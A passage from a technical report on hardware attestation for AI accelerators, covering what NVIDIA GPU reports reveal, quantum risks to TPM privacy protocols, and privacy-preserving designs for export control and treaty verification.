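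| Evidence an attacker records today | What a quantum computer could reveal |
|---|---|
| Commitment with a ring signature or the 2006 proof | Nothing about the configuration |
| Revocation check that includes U | The exact configuration |
| DAA signature | Which signatures came from the same chip |
| Signature by a key with a policy | Nothing about the configuration |
| Quote with a random register | Nothing in practice, since testing guesses would take about 2¹²⁸ steps |
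| Measurements sent to a remote TEE or proxy under older encryption | The exact configuration |

The last row applies if the platform and the remote machine agree on their encryption key using a method that relies on discrete logarithms or factoring. Newer methods that resist quantum computers would protect the measurements.

Replacing the chip's signature is the simplest repair, because the rest of an ordinary quote, as *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes it, can stay the same. ML-DSA, a signature scheme that the US standards institute NIST approved in 2024, is based on problems on high-dimensional lattices that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. Its shortest signatures take 2,420 bytes, compared with 256 for the RSA signature in the earlier protocols. TPMs and TEEs can use it only if the chip supports it, and Russinovich and colleagues expect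 the change to be slow because many parties must coordinate and may need new hardware.

Zero-knowledge proofs are software, so their users can replace them sooner, but Russinovich and colleagues consider the quantum-resistant versions less efficient and less mature. The 2008 protocol would need replacements for both its commitment and its ring signature. Yuen and colleagues provide a lattice-based version of DualRing, but using it with keys derived from one commitment would first require a new security proof.

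General-purpose proofs that rely only on hash functions already exist. They suit the quote with a random register because that quote's commitment is a hash. If the TPM signed the quote with ML-DSA, neither the evidence nor the proof would depend on factoring or discrete logarithms.

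## What does an AI accelerator's attestation supply, and what does it reveal?

Since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have been able to attest themselves without a TPM. This is part of confidential computing, a mode that hides a customer's data and models from the machine's operator. The GPU works with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, and the virtual machine needs evidence that the GPU is genuine before sending it anything secret. NVIDIA publishes few technical details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process by intercepting an H100's certificates and reports.

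### From the fused key to the signed report

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key, the device identity key, into each GPU and issues a certificate for it. When the GPU starts, boot code that nobody can change loads the first piece of updatable firmware and authenticates it. The GPU then combines its fused secret with measurements of certain firmware to derive the key that will sign its reports:

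attestation key = F(fused secret, firmware measurements)

Here F stands for the derivation function. The device identity key signs a certificate for the public half of the attestation key. A checking program in the virtual machine then takes these steps:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation certificate and the device identity certificate. NVIDIA's driver supplies the other three, which lead up to the company's root certificate.
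2. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver. It then checks the signatures along the chain and asks NVIDIA's revocation service about each certificate.
3. It sends the GPU a random number and receives a signed report. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. A separate block of data identifies the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card.
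4. It checks the signature on the report, and uses the driver and VBIOS identifiers to download two files of reference values from NVIDIA.
5. It checks NVIDIA's signatures on these files through another certificate chain.
6. It compares the records with the values that the files allow. If one doesn't match, attestation fails.

If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state. The GPU runs no programs before then, according to the company white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

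A remote customer cannot see the checking program run, but can either rely on the processor's attestation that the virtual machine runs the right program or check the GPU's evidence directly. NVIDIA's software exports the random number, the report and the certificate chain together to allow direct checking, as the sample output in the company's *Getting Started* guide shows.

### How the parts correspond to a TPM's

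| TPM | NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|
| Registers, which can each combine many measurements | Measurement records, which each contain the hash of one component |
| Quote, which signs a digest of the registers | Report, which includes the records themselves |
| Attestation keys, which the owner can create as needed | One attestation key, which depends on the chip and its firmware |
| Authority that certifies the attestation key | The GPU's device identity key, which NVIDIA has certified |
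| Reference values, usually from the manufacturer | Reference files, which NVIDIA signs and hosts |

Like a quote, the GPU's report is binary attestation, so a harmless change can make it fail verification. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel. The repaired GPU works normally, but its measurements change. Driver versions before 550.127.05 did not recognise the new values as valid, so repaired GPUs could fail attestation although nobody had tampered with them. In its advisory, NVIDIA asked owners to upgrade the driver and, if a GPU failed attestation before then, to show the advisory to their security teams.

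NVIDIA writes the firmware and also generates, during each VBIOS build, the VBIOS reference values that measurements are compared against. Most of the firmware is closed, so nobody else can compile it and calculate the values independently. Imamura points out that with closed software the verifier has to fully trust whoever supplies the reference values. In the 2004 IBM protocol's terms, NVIDIA is both the component directory, which identifies the firmware, and the only certifier of its quality. A match proves that NVIDIA released the firmware but provides no independent evidence of how it behaves.

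Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the GPU's secure boot rejects firmware without NVIDIA's signature, so if secure boot works, every genuine GPU runs NVIDIA's firmware whether or not anybody asks for a report. The report mainly adds the firmware version and the settings. An old version may have known vulnerabilities, which is why a customer needs these details and why an operator may want to hide them.

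### Where the version leaks

| Part of the process | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Measurement records | The firmware and settings, by comparison with NVIDIA's files, and sometimes a repair to the chip |
| Block of identifiers | The driver and VBIOS versions |
| Attestation certificate | An identifier for some of the firmware, and a public key that changes with it |
| Device identity certificate | The individual chip |
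| Download of reference files | The driver and VBIOS versions, to NVIDIA |
| Revocation queries | The individual chip, to NVIDIA |

An operator could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its GPU runs one of NVIDIA's current releases without revealing which. The proof would show that the operator has a validly signed report whose measurement records match one of the reference files. It would also have to hide the block of identifiers, because the verifier could read the versions from it. The operator could not just delete the measurement records from the report, because the GPU signed the whole report and the signature would no longer verify.

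The attestation certificate also identifies firmware, though less obviously and perhaps less precisely. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which documents the possible results, includes a check that the firmware ID in the certificate matches the report. Gu and colleagues' account suggests that the ID's derivation covers the first updatable code, which usually comes with the driver. If several driver releases share that code, the ID will only narrow the version down to those releases.

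Even without the ID, the key could reveal the version to verifiers who share records. Suppose a bank receives a full report in March and records that a GPU used key K₁ with driver 550.90.07. In June, a second customer receives a proof that hides the report but includes the certificate. If the certificate is for K₁, the second customer can learn from the bank that the measured firmware hasn't changed. If the same GPU now has a different key, the operator has updated that firmware since March. Someone who sees a key for the first time can't work out the firmware from it, because the derivation also uses the fused secret. To be safe, the proof should hide the attestation certificate too.

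The last two leaks in the table go to NVIDIA, not the customer. A checking program that requests only the reference files it needs will reveal the versions to the server. It could avoid this by downloading the files for every supported release in advance. Revocation checks are harder to keep private, because the program queries the status of one particular chip's certificate. A published list of revoked certificates would let the program check the certificate without sending a query.

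The number of supported configurations also limits how much any scheme can hide. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the combinations of GPU, VBIOS and driver that support confidential computing. If 16 combinations fit the customer's GPU model, even a perfect proof hides at most four bits of information about which one is in use, and less if most operators install the latest release.

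### Why the certificate identifies the chip

Each device identity certificate contains the public key of one GPU, so anyone who sees the certificate twice knows that the same GPU attested both times. NVIDIA does not appear to offer an equivalent of Direct Anonymous Attestation that would prevent this.

Chip identities can also reveal the size of a fleet. Suppose a customer receives reports from 100 GPUs in March and 100 in April, and five GPUs appear both times. If the provider assigns GPUs at random, it has about 100 · 100 / 5 = 2,000. A regulator that wants to count chips would welcome this estimate, but a cloud provider may not want competitors to have it.

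A customer who can run programs on the GPU may recognise it even without a certificate. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, timed how long each processing unit on a GPU took to reach different regions of memory. The pattern barely changed during six hours of full load on an RTX 5090, and it distinguished that GPU from an RTX PRO 6000 without error. The experiment doesn't show that the method can distinguish two GPUs of the same model, although Alpay and Alpay cite earlier work that did distinguish such GPUs. Hiding the certificate therefore conceals the GPU's identity best from a verifier who sees only the attestation evidence.

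Alpay and Alpay developed a method for customers whose rented GPUs offer no attestation, as is common with consumer and workstation models. It can detect a substituted GPU, but it cannot show which firmware is running.

### What NVIDIA's hosted service returns

Customers can run the checks themselves or send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which runs inside an attested enclave in the cloud. The service returns an overall result in one signed token, and the details for each GPU in separate tokens. According to *GPU Claims*, the details include:

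- the exact driver and VBIOS versions, for example 550.90.07 and 96.00.9F.00.01
- the hardware model and a unique device identifier
- whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is enabled
- whether the measurements matched the reference values

The claims about secure boot and debugging are already properties, but they come with the exact version, so the customer learns the configuration anyway. A failed attestation can reveal even more, since in the oldest format the service could list each record that failed to match, with its expected and actual values. The token can also contain a warning that a reference file's certificate is on hold, which is how NVIDIA marks pre-release drivers. Since December 2024, according to NVIDIA's *Releases* notes, a client has to opt in before such a driver can pass.

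The overall token is much more private. It contains the result, the random number and a hash of each GPU's details, but not the details themselves. An operator could show a customer this token alone, with NVIDIA acting as a verification proxy. The customer would learn that the GPUs passed NVIDIA's checks, but not which models they were. NVIDIA would still see everything, and according to its privacy notice, it collects IP addresses and the certificates that uniquely identify each GPU. An operator that wants to hide its fleet from NVIDIA, or a government that doesn't trust an American manufacturer's judgement, would need another approach.

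Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service for GPU owners and cloud tenants, runs integrity checks daily or on demand and receives only a pass or a fail from the attestation service. This does little for privacy, because Fleet Intelligence also monitors the machines' drivers and firmware.

Other companies' attestation services still depend on NVIDIA's. Intel's service, for example, checks the processor's evidence itself, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and combines the two results in one token. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, proposes a common format for such combined results on Microsoft's cloud.

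### Attesting many GPUs together

Large AI models need many GPUs, and each GPU produces its own report. On Hopper, one virtual machine can use a single GPU or a complete server with eight GPUs and four switches. In the eight-GPU mode, attestation also covers the switches, but data travels unencrypted over NVLink, the connection between the GPUs.

Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts these links. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the attestation process and resulting claims for a single GPU are the same as on Hopper. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes listed only the single-GPU mode for Blackwell, but support has since grown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports results from eight B200s running together in confidential mode, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You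 Down* also lists the newer B300.

In May 2026, Red Hat (2026) still described support for Rubin, the following generation, as a future feature. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page now lists Rubin as supported. The Vera Rubin NVL72 system contains 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and NVIDIA extends confidential computing across the whole rack. The rack's NVLink 6 switches and several of its network chips can also attest.

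A set of valid reports does not prove that the GPUs belong to one machine. Suppose one of eight GPUs has vulnerable firmware. A dishonest operator could forward that GPU's challenge to a ninth GPU elsewhere, and the verifier would receive eight genuine, satisfactory reports. In a conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026) of NVIDIA listed binding separate parts into one trusted system among the problems the industry still has to solve.

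One way to show that the parts belong together is to have each report its neighbours. The newest version of *GPU Claims* has an optional field for unique identifiers of the links between a GPU and its switches. A verifier could use these identifiers to check that all the devices are connected, but they would also identify the machine. Even without this field, an eight-GPU server reveals eight chip identities. Hiding the configuration of a large system therefore requires hiding all the certificates and link identifiers while still proving that the parts belong together.

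### How other designs differ

Much less is public about attestation on other makers' accelerators. Gu and colleagues mention research designs for Graphcore's IPUs and for neural processing units. Their designers can usually change the hardware more freely than researchers who work with NVIDIA's GPUs.

NVIDIA's reports use SPDM, an industry standard that defines how a device sends its certificates and signed measurements. Other makers' accelerators that follow SPDM could therefore leak similar information. But the standard also lets a device report a security version number, which the manufacturer raises only when it fixes a serious flaw. Many releases can share one security version number, so the number is closer to a property than a hash is.

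Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed together, lets outsiders inspect the hardware design and firmware that do the measuring. A verifier would therefore have to trust the manufacturer less, although the rest of the accelerator's firmware could remain closed. Caliptra would not hide the configuration, because it derives keys from firmware measurements and puts the firmware's hash in the certificate.

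### What the report leaves out

A GPU's attestation report does not cover the GPU's driver, which runs on the CPU. Despite their name, the report's "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. In a forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that the GPU still passed attestation after they loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's driver. The CPU's attestation therefore has to cover the driver, along with the operating system and the application.

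The report also contains nothing about the GPU's work. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, before the virtual machine receives any secrets. The report would be the same whether the GPU then served a chatbot or trained a new model. Repeating the attestation would show that the firmware hadn't changed, but not how much computing the GPU had done or for whom. Evidence of that work has to come from measured software in the virtual machine, as in *PAL\*M*, which hashes the models and data it handles.

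All of this evidence can be trusted only if the signing keys stay secret. Nertney and Mandakolathur include simple physical attacks, such as eavesdropping on the connection between the processor and the GPU, in the threat model for NVIDIA's design, but exclude sophisticated ones. Cheap physical attacks such as TEE.fail have already extracted attestation keys from current TEEs. The processor's key matters as much as the GPU's, because if the operator can forge the processor's report, the customer no longer knows which driver or application controls the GPU, even if the GPU's own report is genuine. The risk is greatest when the machine's owner is the party under scrutiny, such as a company proving to a foreign government how it uses its chips, because the owner then has both physical access and a motive to cheat.

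## Which designs could carry over to AI accelerators?

How useful a design is depends on who asks for the proof and what they want to know. A cloud customer asks the least, because it wants to protect its data and has little interest in what else the provider's machines do. In *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI services, the customer can confirm that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA Hopper chip, that confidential mode is on and that the measurements match known good values.

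*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the US think tank IAPS, divides export enforcement into checks on where a chip is, who has access to it and what they use it for. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, concentrates on location. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require exported AI chips to have, within a year of enactment, a mechanism that shows whether anyone has diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits, but it would have to use techniques that were feasible on the date of enactment. That timetable would favour designs that work with existing chips.

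The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told a congressman the company could meet them. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the bill would go into the Senate's annual defence bill. In early December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a set of chip bills for the year-end defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

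A treaty inspector has the hardest task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) gives three examples of what inspectors might check: where AI chips are, whether known chips are doing large-scale training, and whether a model's evaluation results are genuine. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists hardware attestation alongside audit trails and whistleblower protection. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could turn broad goals into concrete claims that each can check. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* comes closest to recommending property-based attestation. It says the parties should define a narrow set of claims for outsiders to check, and withhold model weights, data and unrelated infrastructure details.

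Estimates of readiness depend on the adversary. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates remote attestation based on commercial TEEs as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Attestation that can withstand a state with physical access still requires research and development. The concern about physical attacks still holds, but Ansari's caution also rests on the outdated assumption that confidential computing cannot yet cover several GPUs together. Asad and Grunseid have since benchmarked it on eight.

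*Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that companies could comply within two to three years with a rule requiring models to answer requests inside attested TEEs. Google, for example, already sells confidential virtual machines but does not offer attested execution for Gemini requests through Vertex AI. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* expects that, with serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-specialist's overview, says that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

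None of these proposals appears to specify how an accelerator would prove a property while hiding its configuration, so the judgements below are inferences from how the designs work, except those with a named source.

### What start-up measurements can support

Start-up measurements show which firmware and settings a GPU loaded. They can support a claim about a required control if the control is part of that firmware. Ansari describes proposals for a licence check that would cut a GPU to 1% of its performance when its licence expired, and for a limit of less than 1 GB/s on traffic between chips outside an approved group. If NVIDIA built either control, an attestation report could show that it was present and switched on. Someone would still have to examine the firmware to establish that the control worked.

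| What the verifier wants to know | Can start-up measurements show it? |
|---|---|
| Approved firmware is running | Yes, unless an attacker has exploited a bug in it since start-up |
| Confidential mode is on and debugging is off | Yes |
| A required control is installed and switched on | Yes, if the measurements cover the control and its settings |
| The chip is in an approved country | No |
| An approved customer is using the chip | No |
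| The chip is not training a large model | Only if the measured configuration makes such training impossible |
| A model achieved a certain score on a test | No |

Ansari describes a way to check a chip's location. A server sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method fails if someone copies the chip's key to a machine near the server. The server also has to know which chip replied, so the check can keep the chip's configuration private but not its identity.

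It is harder to tell what a chip does after start-up. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out that the machine's administrator can reset, forge or suppress the usage counters on current GPUs. They tested puzzles instead. A verifier sends the GPU computations, such as large matrix multiplications, with random inputs and times the answers. If the GPU should take two seconds per puzzle but averages three, it may be busy with something else. This method does not rely on trusted firmware, but the puzzles use power and the evidence is only statistical.

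Measured software such as *PAL*M* can keep a more precise record of each computation. Attestation then has to show that the right measuring program was running. Property-based designs could help if the owner wants to keep the rest of the software private.

### How accelerators differ from PCs

NVIDIA signs all the firmware on its GPUs, so the number of acceptable configurations does not double with every optional patch, as it can on a PC. Its reference files are already close to an agreed list. This removes the main objection to the list-based protocol, that the list could grow to a million entries. The main advantage of the 2006 certificates is that the size of the evidence does not depend on the number of configurations, and this also becomes less important.

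A short list of configurations also hides less about which one an accelerator runs. A list of 80 equally common configurations hides log₂ 80 ≈ 6.3 bits. If 80% of accelerators run the newest configuration and the rest are spread evenly over the other 79, the list hides only about 2 bits.

The GPU reports 64 measurement records, but the protocols take a single number, cs. The simplest solution is to hash all 64 records together and list every acceptable combination, but the list could get long because a reference file can allow more than one value for a record. If ten records each had two allowed values that could vary independently, one firmware release would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries.

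Proving each record separately keeps the lists short but introduces a risk. Suppose releases A and B are both acceptable, and a modified GPU reports records of which half match A and half match B. Each record is on the list of acceptable values for that record, so the GPU passes, although nobody has approved the mixture. The proof must therefore also show that all the records match the same release. A general-purpose proof can easily include this check, but the ring signature would need an addition.

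The software that controls the GPU is more like a PC's. Drivers, operating systems and applications vary between operators, and some of the code is secret. Imamura points out that even the 2008 protocol requires someone to inspect each configuration before it goes on the list, which rules out code that nobody outside the company may see. An auditor program in a TEE could certify such code instead. Imamura sketches this for a secret model on an open-source server. The auditor tests the model and signs the score together with a hash of the weights. The server reports the hash of the weights it loads, so one audit can serve any number of machines.

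The last difference is the adversary. PC owners also had physical access to their machines, but few had the laboratory equipment to attack the chips. Ansari distinguishes between commercial actors, who would mostly look for software flaws; well-resourced groups that could attack a chip through its power supply; and states that could open chips and edit their circuits. Ansari argues that attacks on individual chips do not scale, because probing thousands of them is too expensive even for a state, and that it is enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find. This argument holds only if a key stolen from one chip cannot be used to impersonate others, which some of the designs make harder to guarantee.

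### A proxy that reads the reports

A verification proxy would work with today's accelerators because it needs only the reports they already produce. NVIDIA's attestation service can act as one if the owner passes on only the overall result. A regulator, an industry body or the owner could run another, using NVIDIA's reference files. The 64 records are not a problem, because the proxy reads them all and can apply whatever rule the parties agree on.

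Withdrawal is fast. Once the operator deletes the reference values for the bad firmware, the next check fails, although a platform with a stored result could still use that result until it expired.

Someone who extracts a GPU's key can send the proxy forged reports in that GPU's name. But the proxy receives each GPU's certificate, so it can detect the same GPU in two places and block it. The proxy's own signing key is a more valuable target, because a thief could use it to certify any accelerator until verifiers stopped accepting the key.

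The proxy's operator learns the firmware version of every accelerator it checks. Few cloud customers would mind this, and most providers wouldn't mind if they ran the proxy themselves. Two rival governments would struggle to find an operator they both trusted, since the largest cloud providers are American or Chinese.

### Designs that need a different report

The certificate protocol of 2006 and the list protocol of 2008 both require the chip to sign a commitment to its measurements. NVIDIA's GPUs do not appear to offer this. Their security processors already sign reports and negotiate encryption keys, so a firmware update might be enough to add this feature. Only NVIDIA could supply the update, because the GPUs reject firmware from anyone else.

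NVIDIA would also have to change the signing key, because the current one depends on the firmware and can help identify the version. Using one key for all versions would solve this, but an attacker who extracted the key through a bug in old firmware could then sign for new firmware too. A scheme like Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) could hide the certificate and keep a separate key for each version, but would be a bigger change.

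With these changes, either protocol could hide the configuration from everyone outside the platform. The list protocol seems better for firmware because it needs no shared certificate issuer and can withdraw a configuration at the next attestation. It would have to use the chained ring signature, which prevents the forgery.

Someone who stole one chip's key could claim any certified or listed configuration, but only for that chip. If DAA hid the chip's identity by using a new random base each time, the thief could use the same key to attest for every chip in a data centre. The base should therefore be derived from the verifier's name. Each chip then has a single value of K, the number that identifies it to that verifier, so a verifier that expects 10,000 accelerators can require 10,000 different values.

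Group signatures are a poor fit. In the 2004 design, every platform with the same configuration signs with the same private key. With 10,000 accelerators and 80 configurations, 125 would share each key on average, and 8,000 would share one if 80% ran the same release. A thief could extract that key from one machine and use it anywhere. Excluding the key from the group would make all 8,000 honest accelerators fail attestation until the issuer replaced their keys. The issuer could give each chip its own key, but the issuer would still learn the chip's configuration when checking whether the chip qualified. The GPU would also need a way to lock the key to its firmware. It already derives its attestation key from the firmware, so NVIDIA could probably add this.

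A boot loader that records properties needs the least cryptography. It could record the security version number that the SPDM standard allows. Recording who signed the firmware would not help, because NVIDIA signs it on every genuine GPU. If the 80 configurations shared five security version numbers, the verifier would learn only which of the five applied. The verifier could withdraw a flawed release by raising the minimum number it accepts. NVIDIA would have to report the number in place of the hashes and stop the certificate from identifying the firmware.

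This design requires the most trust in the manufacturer. Someone who stole NVIDIA's firmware signing key could sign malicious firmware with a high version number, and it would pass. A list of exact measurements would catch it, because its hash would not be on the list. A government that suspects NVIDIA of supplying special firmware to certain customers has the same reason to prefer a list.

### Designs that use today's reports

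With a general-purpose zero-knowledge proof, the owner can keep NVIDIA's report private while proving that it is valid and that all 64 records match the same acceptable release. A TPM's host can save work by leaving the signature outside the proof, but the signature on NVIDIA's report has to stay inside because the key that verifies it changes with the firmware.

Nobody outside the platform learns the configuration, and the verifier can withdraw a release by changing the public list. However, the verifier has to trust the proof software and any set-up the proof system needs.

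Stolen keys are more dangerous here than with a proxy, because if the proof hides the chip's certificate, a verifier cannot see that 10,000 proofs all come from one stolen key. The proof could include a tag, calculated as a hash of the device's public key and the verifier's name. Each GPU would always give the same verifier the same tag, so the verifier could tell when many proofs came from one key. NVIDIA could still identify the GPU, because it has the public keys and could calculate every tag. The proof must also show that the certificate is not on a revocation list.

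A proxy inside a TEE avoids the slow proof. The program that already checks the GPU from a confidential virtual machine could report only "acceptable" or "not acceptable". It should run in a separate, small virtual machine, because the processor's attestation measures everything in a virtual machine and would also identify the driver and application if they ran in the same one. The main virtual machine would send its own attestation and the GPU's report to the checking program. Besides the verdict, the verifier would see only the measurement of the checking program, which is public anyway.

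The verifier has to trust the CPU's manufacturer as well as NVIDIA. An owner who extracts the CPU's attestation key can sign a favourable verdict about any number of GPUs, including ones that don't exist. The extra risk is smaller if the verifier also needs to check the driver, because only the CPU's attestation covers the driver in any design. If the verifier needs to check only the GPU's firmware, the TEE adds a second key that an owner could extract to forge a verdict.

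### The designs compared

The entries in this table are inferences. The column on trust leaves out the accelerator's manufacturer, which the verifier has to trust in every design.

| Design | Change to the accelerator | Who learns the configuration | Who else the verifier trusts | When withdrawal takes effect | If someone steals a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification proxy | None | The proxy's operator | The proxy | Next check, or when a stored result expires | A chip's key affects one chip. The proxy's key can pass any chip |
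| Offline certificates with a zero-knowledge proof | Signed commitment and a new way to certify its key | Nobody outside the platform | The certificate issuer | When certificates expire or the revocation list changes | A chip's key can claim any certified configuration. The issuer's key can certify any |
| Ring signature over a list | Same as for offline certificates | Nobody outside the platform | Anyone who advised on the list | Next attestation | A chip's key can claim any listed configuration |
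| Group signatures | Signing key locked to the firmware | The issuer | The issuer | When the group's key changes | Every chip with that configuration needs a new key |
| Property-recording boot loader | New boot firmware and certificates | Nobody outside the platform | Nobody | When the verifier raises the minimum version | A chip's key can claim any version. The manufacturer's firmware key can make bad firmware pass |
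| General-purpose proof over the report | None | Nobody outside the platform | The proof software and any set-up | Next attestation | One chip's key can answer for many chips unless the proof includes a tag |
| Proxy in a TEE | None | Nobody, while the TEE is secure | The CPU's manufacturer and the checking program | Next attestation | A CPU's key can pass any number of chips |

"Nobody outside the platform" applies to the proof itself, not to any queries that the owner sends to NVIDIA's servers.

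### Checking 10,000 accelerators

A rough example shows whether the list protocol could cope with a large data centre. It rests on these assumptions:

- There are 10,000 accelerators and 80 acceptable configurations.
- Each accelerator combines its records into one configuration and can sign a commitment to it.
- Every number takes 32 bytes, and the chip's signature consists of two numbers.
- Checking one list entry takes one operation of 50 microseconds.

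The ring signature contains 81 numbers, the commitment is one more, and the chip's signature adds two:

84 · 32 bytes = 2,688 bytes per accelerator

That is about 2.7 kB for each accelerator and 27 MB for a full round, which would take about two seconds to send over a 100 Mbit/s connection. An ordinary report isn't any smaller. If each of its 64 hashes has 48 bytes, the hashes alone take up 3,072 bytes. The verifier's work is

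10,000 · 80 · 50 microseconds = 40 seconds

on one processor core.

The scheme would be manageable even if the GPU wastefully committed to each of its 64 records separately and each record had its own list of 80 values. The evidence would then come to 168 kB per accelerator and 1.7 GB per round. Checking it would take about 43 minutes on one core, or 40 seconds on 64 cores.

General-purpose proofs take far more work, but the owner does most of it. Hashing 3,072 bytes inside a proof would need about 1.4 million equations, by the same estimate as for a TPM quote, so each GPU's proof would take roughly 30 to 60 seconds. A server with eight GPUs would need four to eight minutes if it made the proofs one after another. That is fast enough for a daily check, and the 1,250 servers could work in parallel.

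Bandwidth and computation are therefore not the obstacle. The list protocol would require NVIDIA to change its reports and the two sides to agree on a list. Every design also requires the keys to stay secret.

### Is the configuration worth hiding?

One argument for a simple proxy is that two to six bits of information about a firmware version seem too little to justify new cryptography, especially when the manufacturer already knows which releases exist and who downloads them. A proxy also works with chips already in use, can withdraw bad firmware within hours and leaves a record that auditors can examine. It is easier to get right than a cryptographic protocol, since the published protocols from 2006 and 2008 both contain errors that would let a platform with an unacceptable configuration pass.

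The best reply is that those few bits add up across a fleet. A proxy's database would show which of 10,000 machines still had a known vulnerability, so anyone who broke into it would have a list of targets. Rival states might also refuse to send such information to each other's nominee, which would rule out the simple design however well it worked.

Hiding the configuration cryptographically makes agreement easier because neither side has to trust a third party with the measurements. An inspector would learn that every accelerator runs acceptable firmware, but not how quickly the owner installs updates or which machines it neglects. An operator that never had these records could not leak them or be forced by a court to disclose them.

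The strongest objection to this is that the owner could install the newest release everywhere and say so. Hiding the version helps only owners who run an older one, and only until the verifier stops accepting it and their machines fail attestation. The protection therefore matters mainly for vulnerabilities that the verifier doesn't yet know about, and during the weeks that a large operator needs to update its machines.

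Owners have a better reason to keep the software above the firmware secret. A company's training code or a government's internal tools may be far more sensitive than a driver version, and no public list will include them. For that software, an attested audit combined with a proxy in a TEE looks more promising than any of the protocols designed for the TPM, as long as the parties can prevent potential attackers from getting physical access to the TEE.

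The parties can start with one design and switch to another later without replacing any accelerators, because an ordinary proxy, a proxy in a TEE and a general-purpose proof all use the same report that NVIDIA's GPUs already produce. Two governments could, for example, begin with a proxy for low-stakes checks before moving to a proof.
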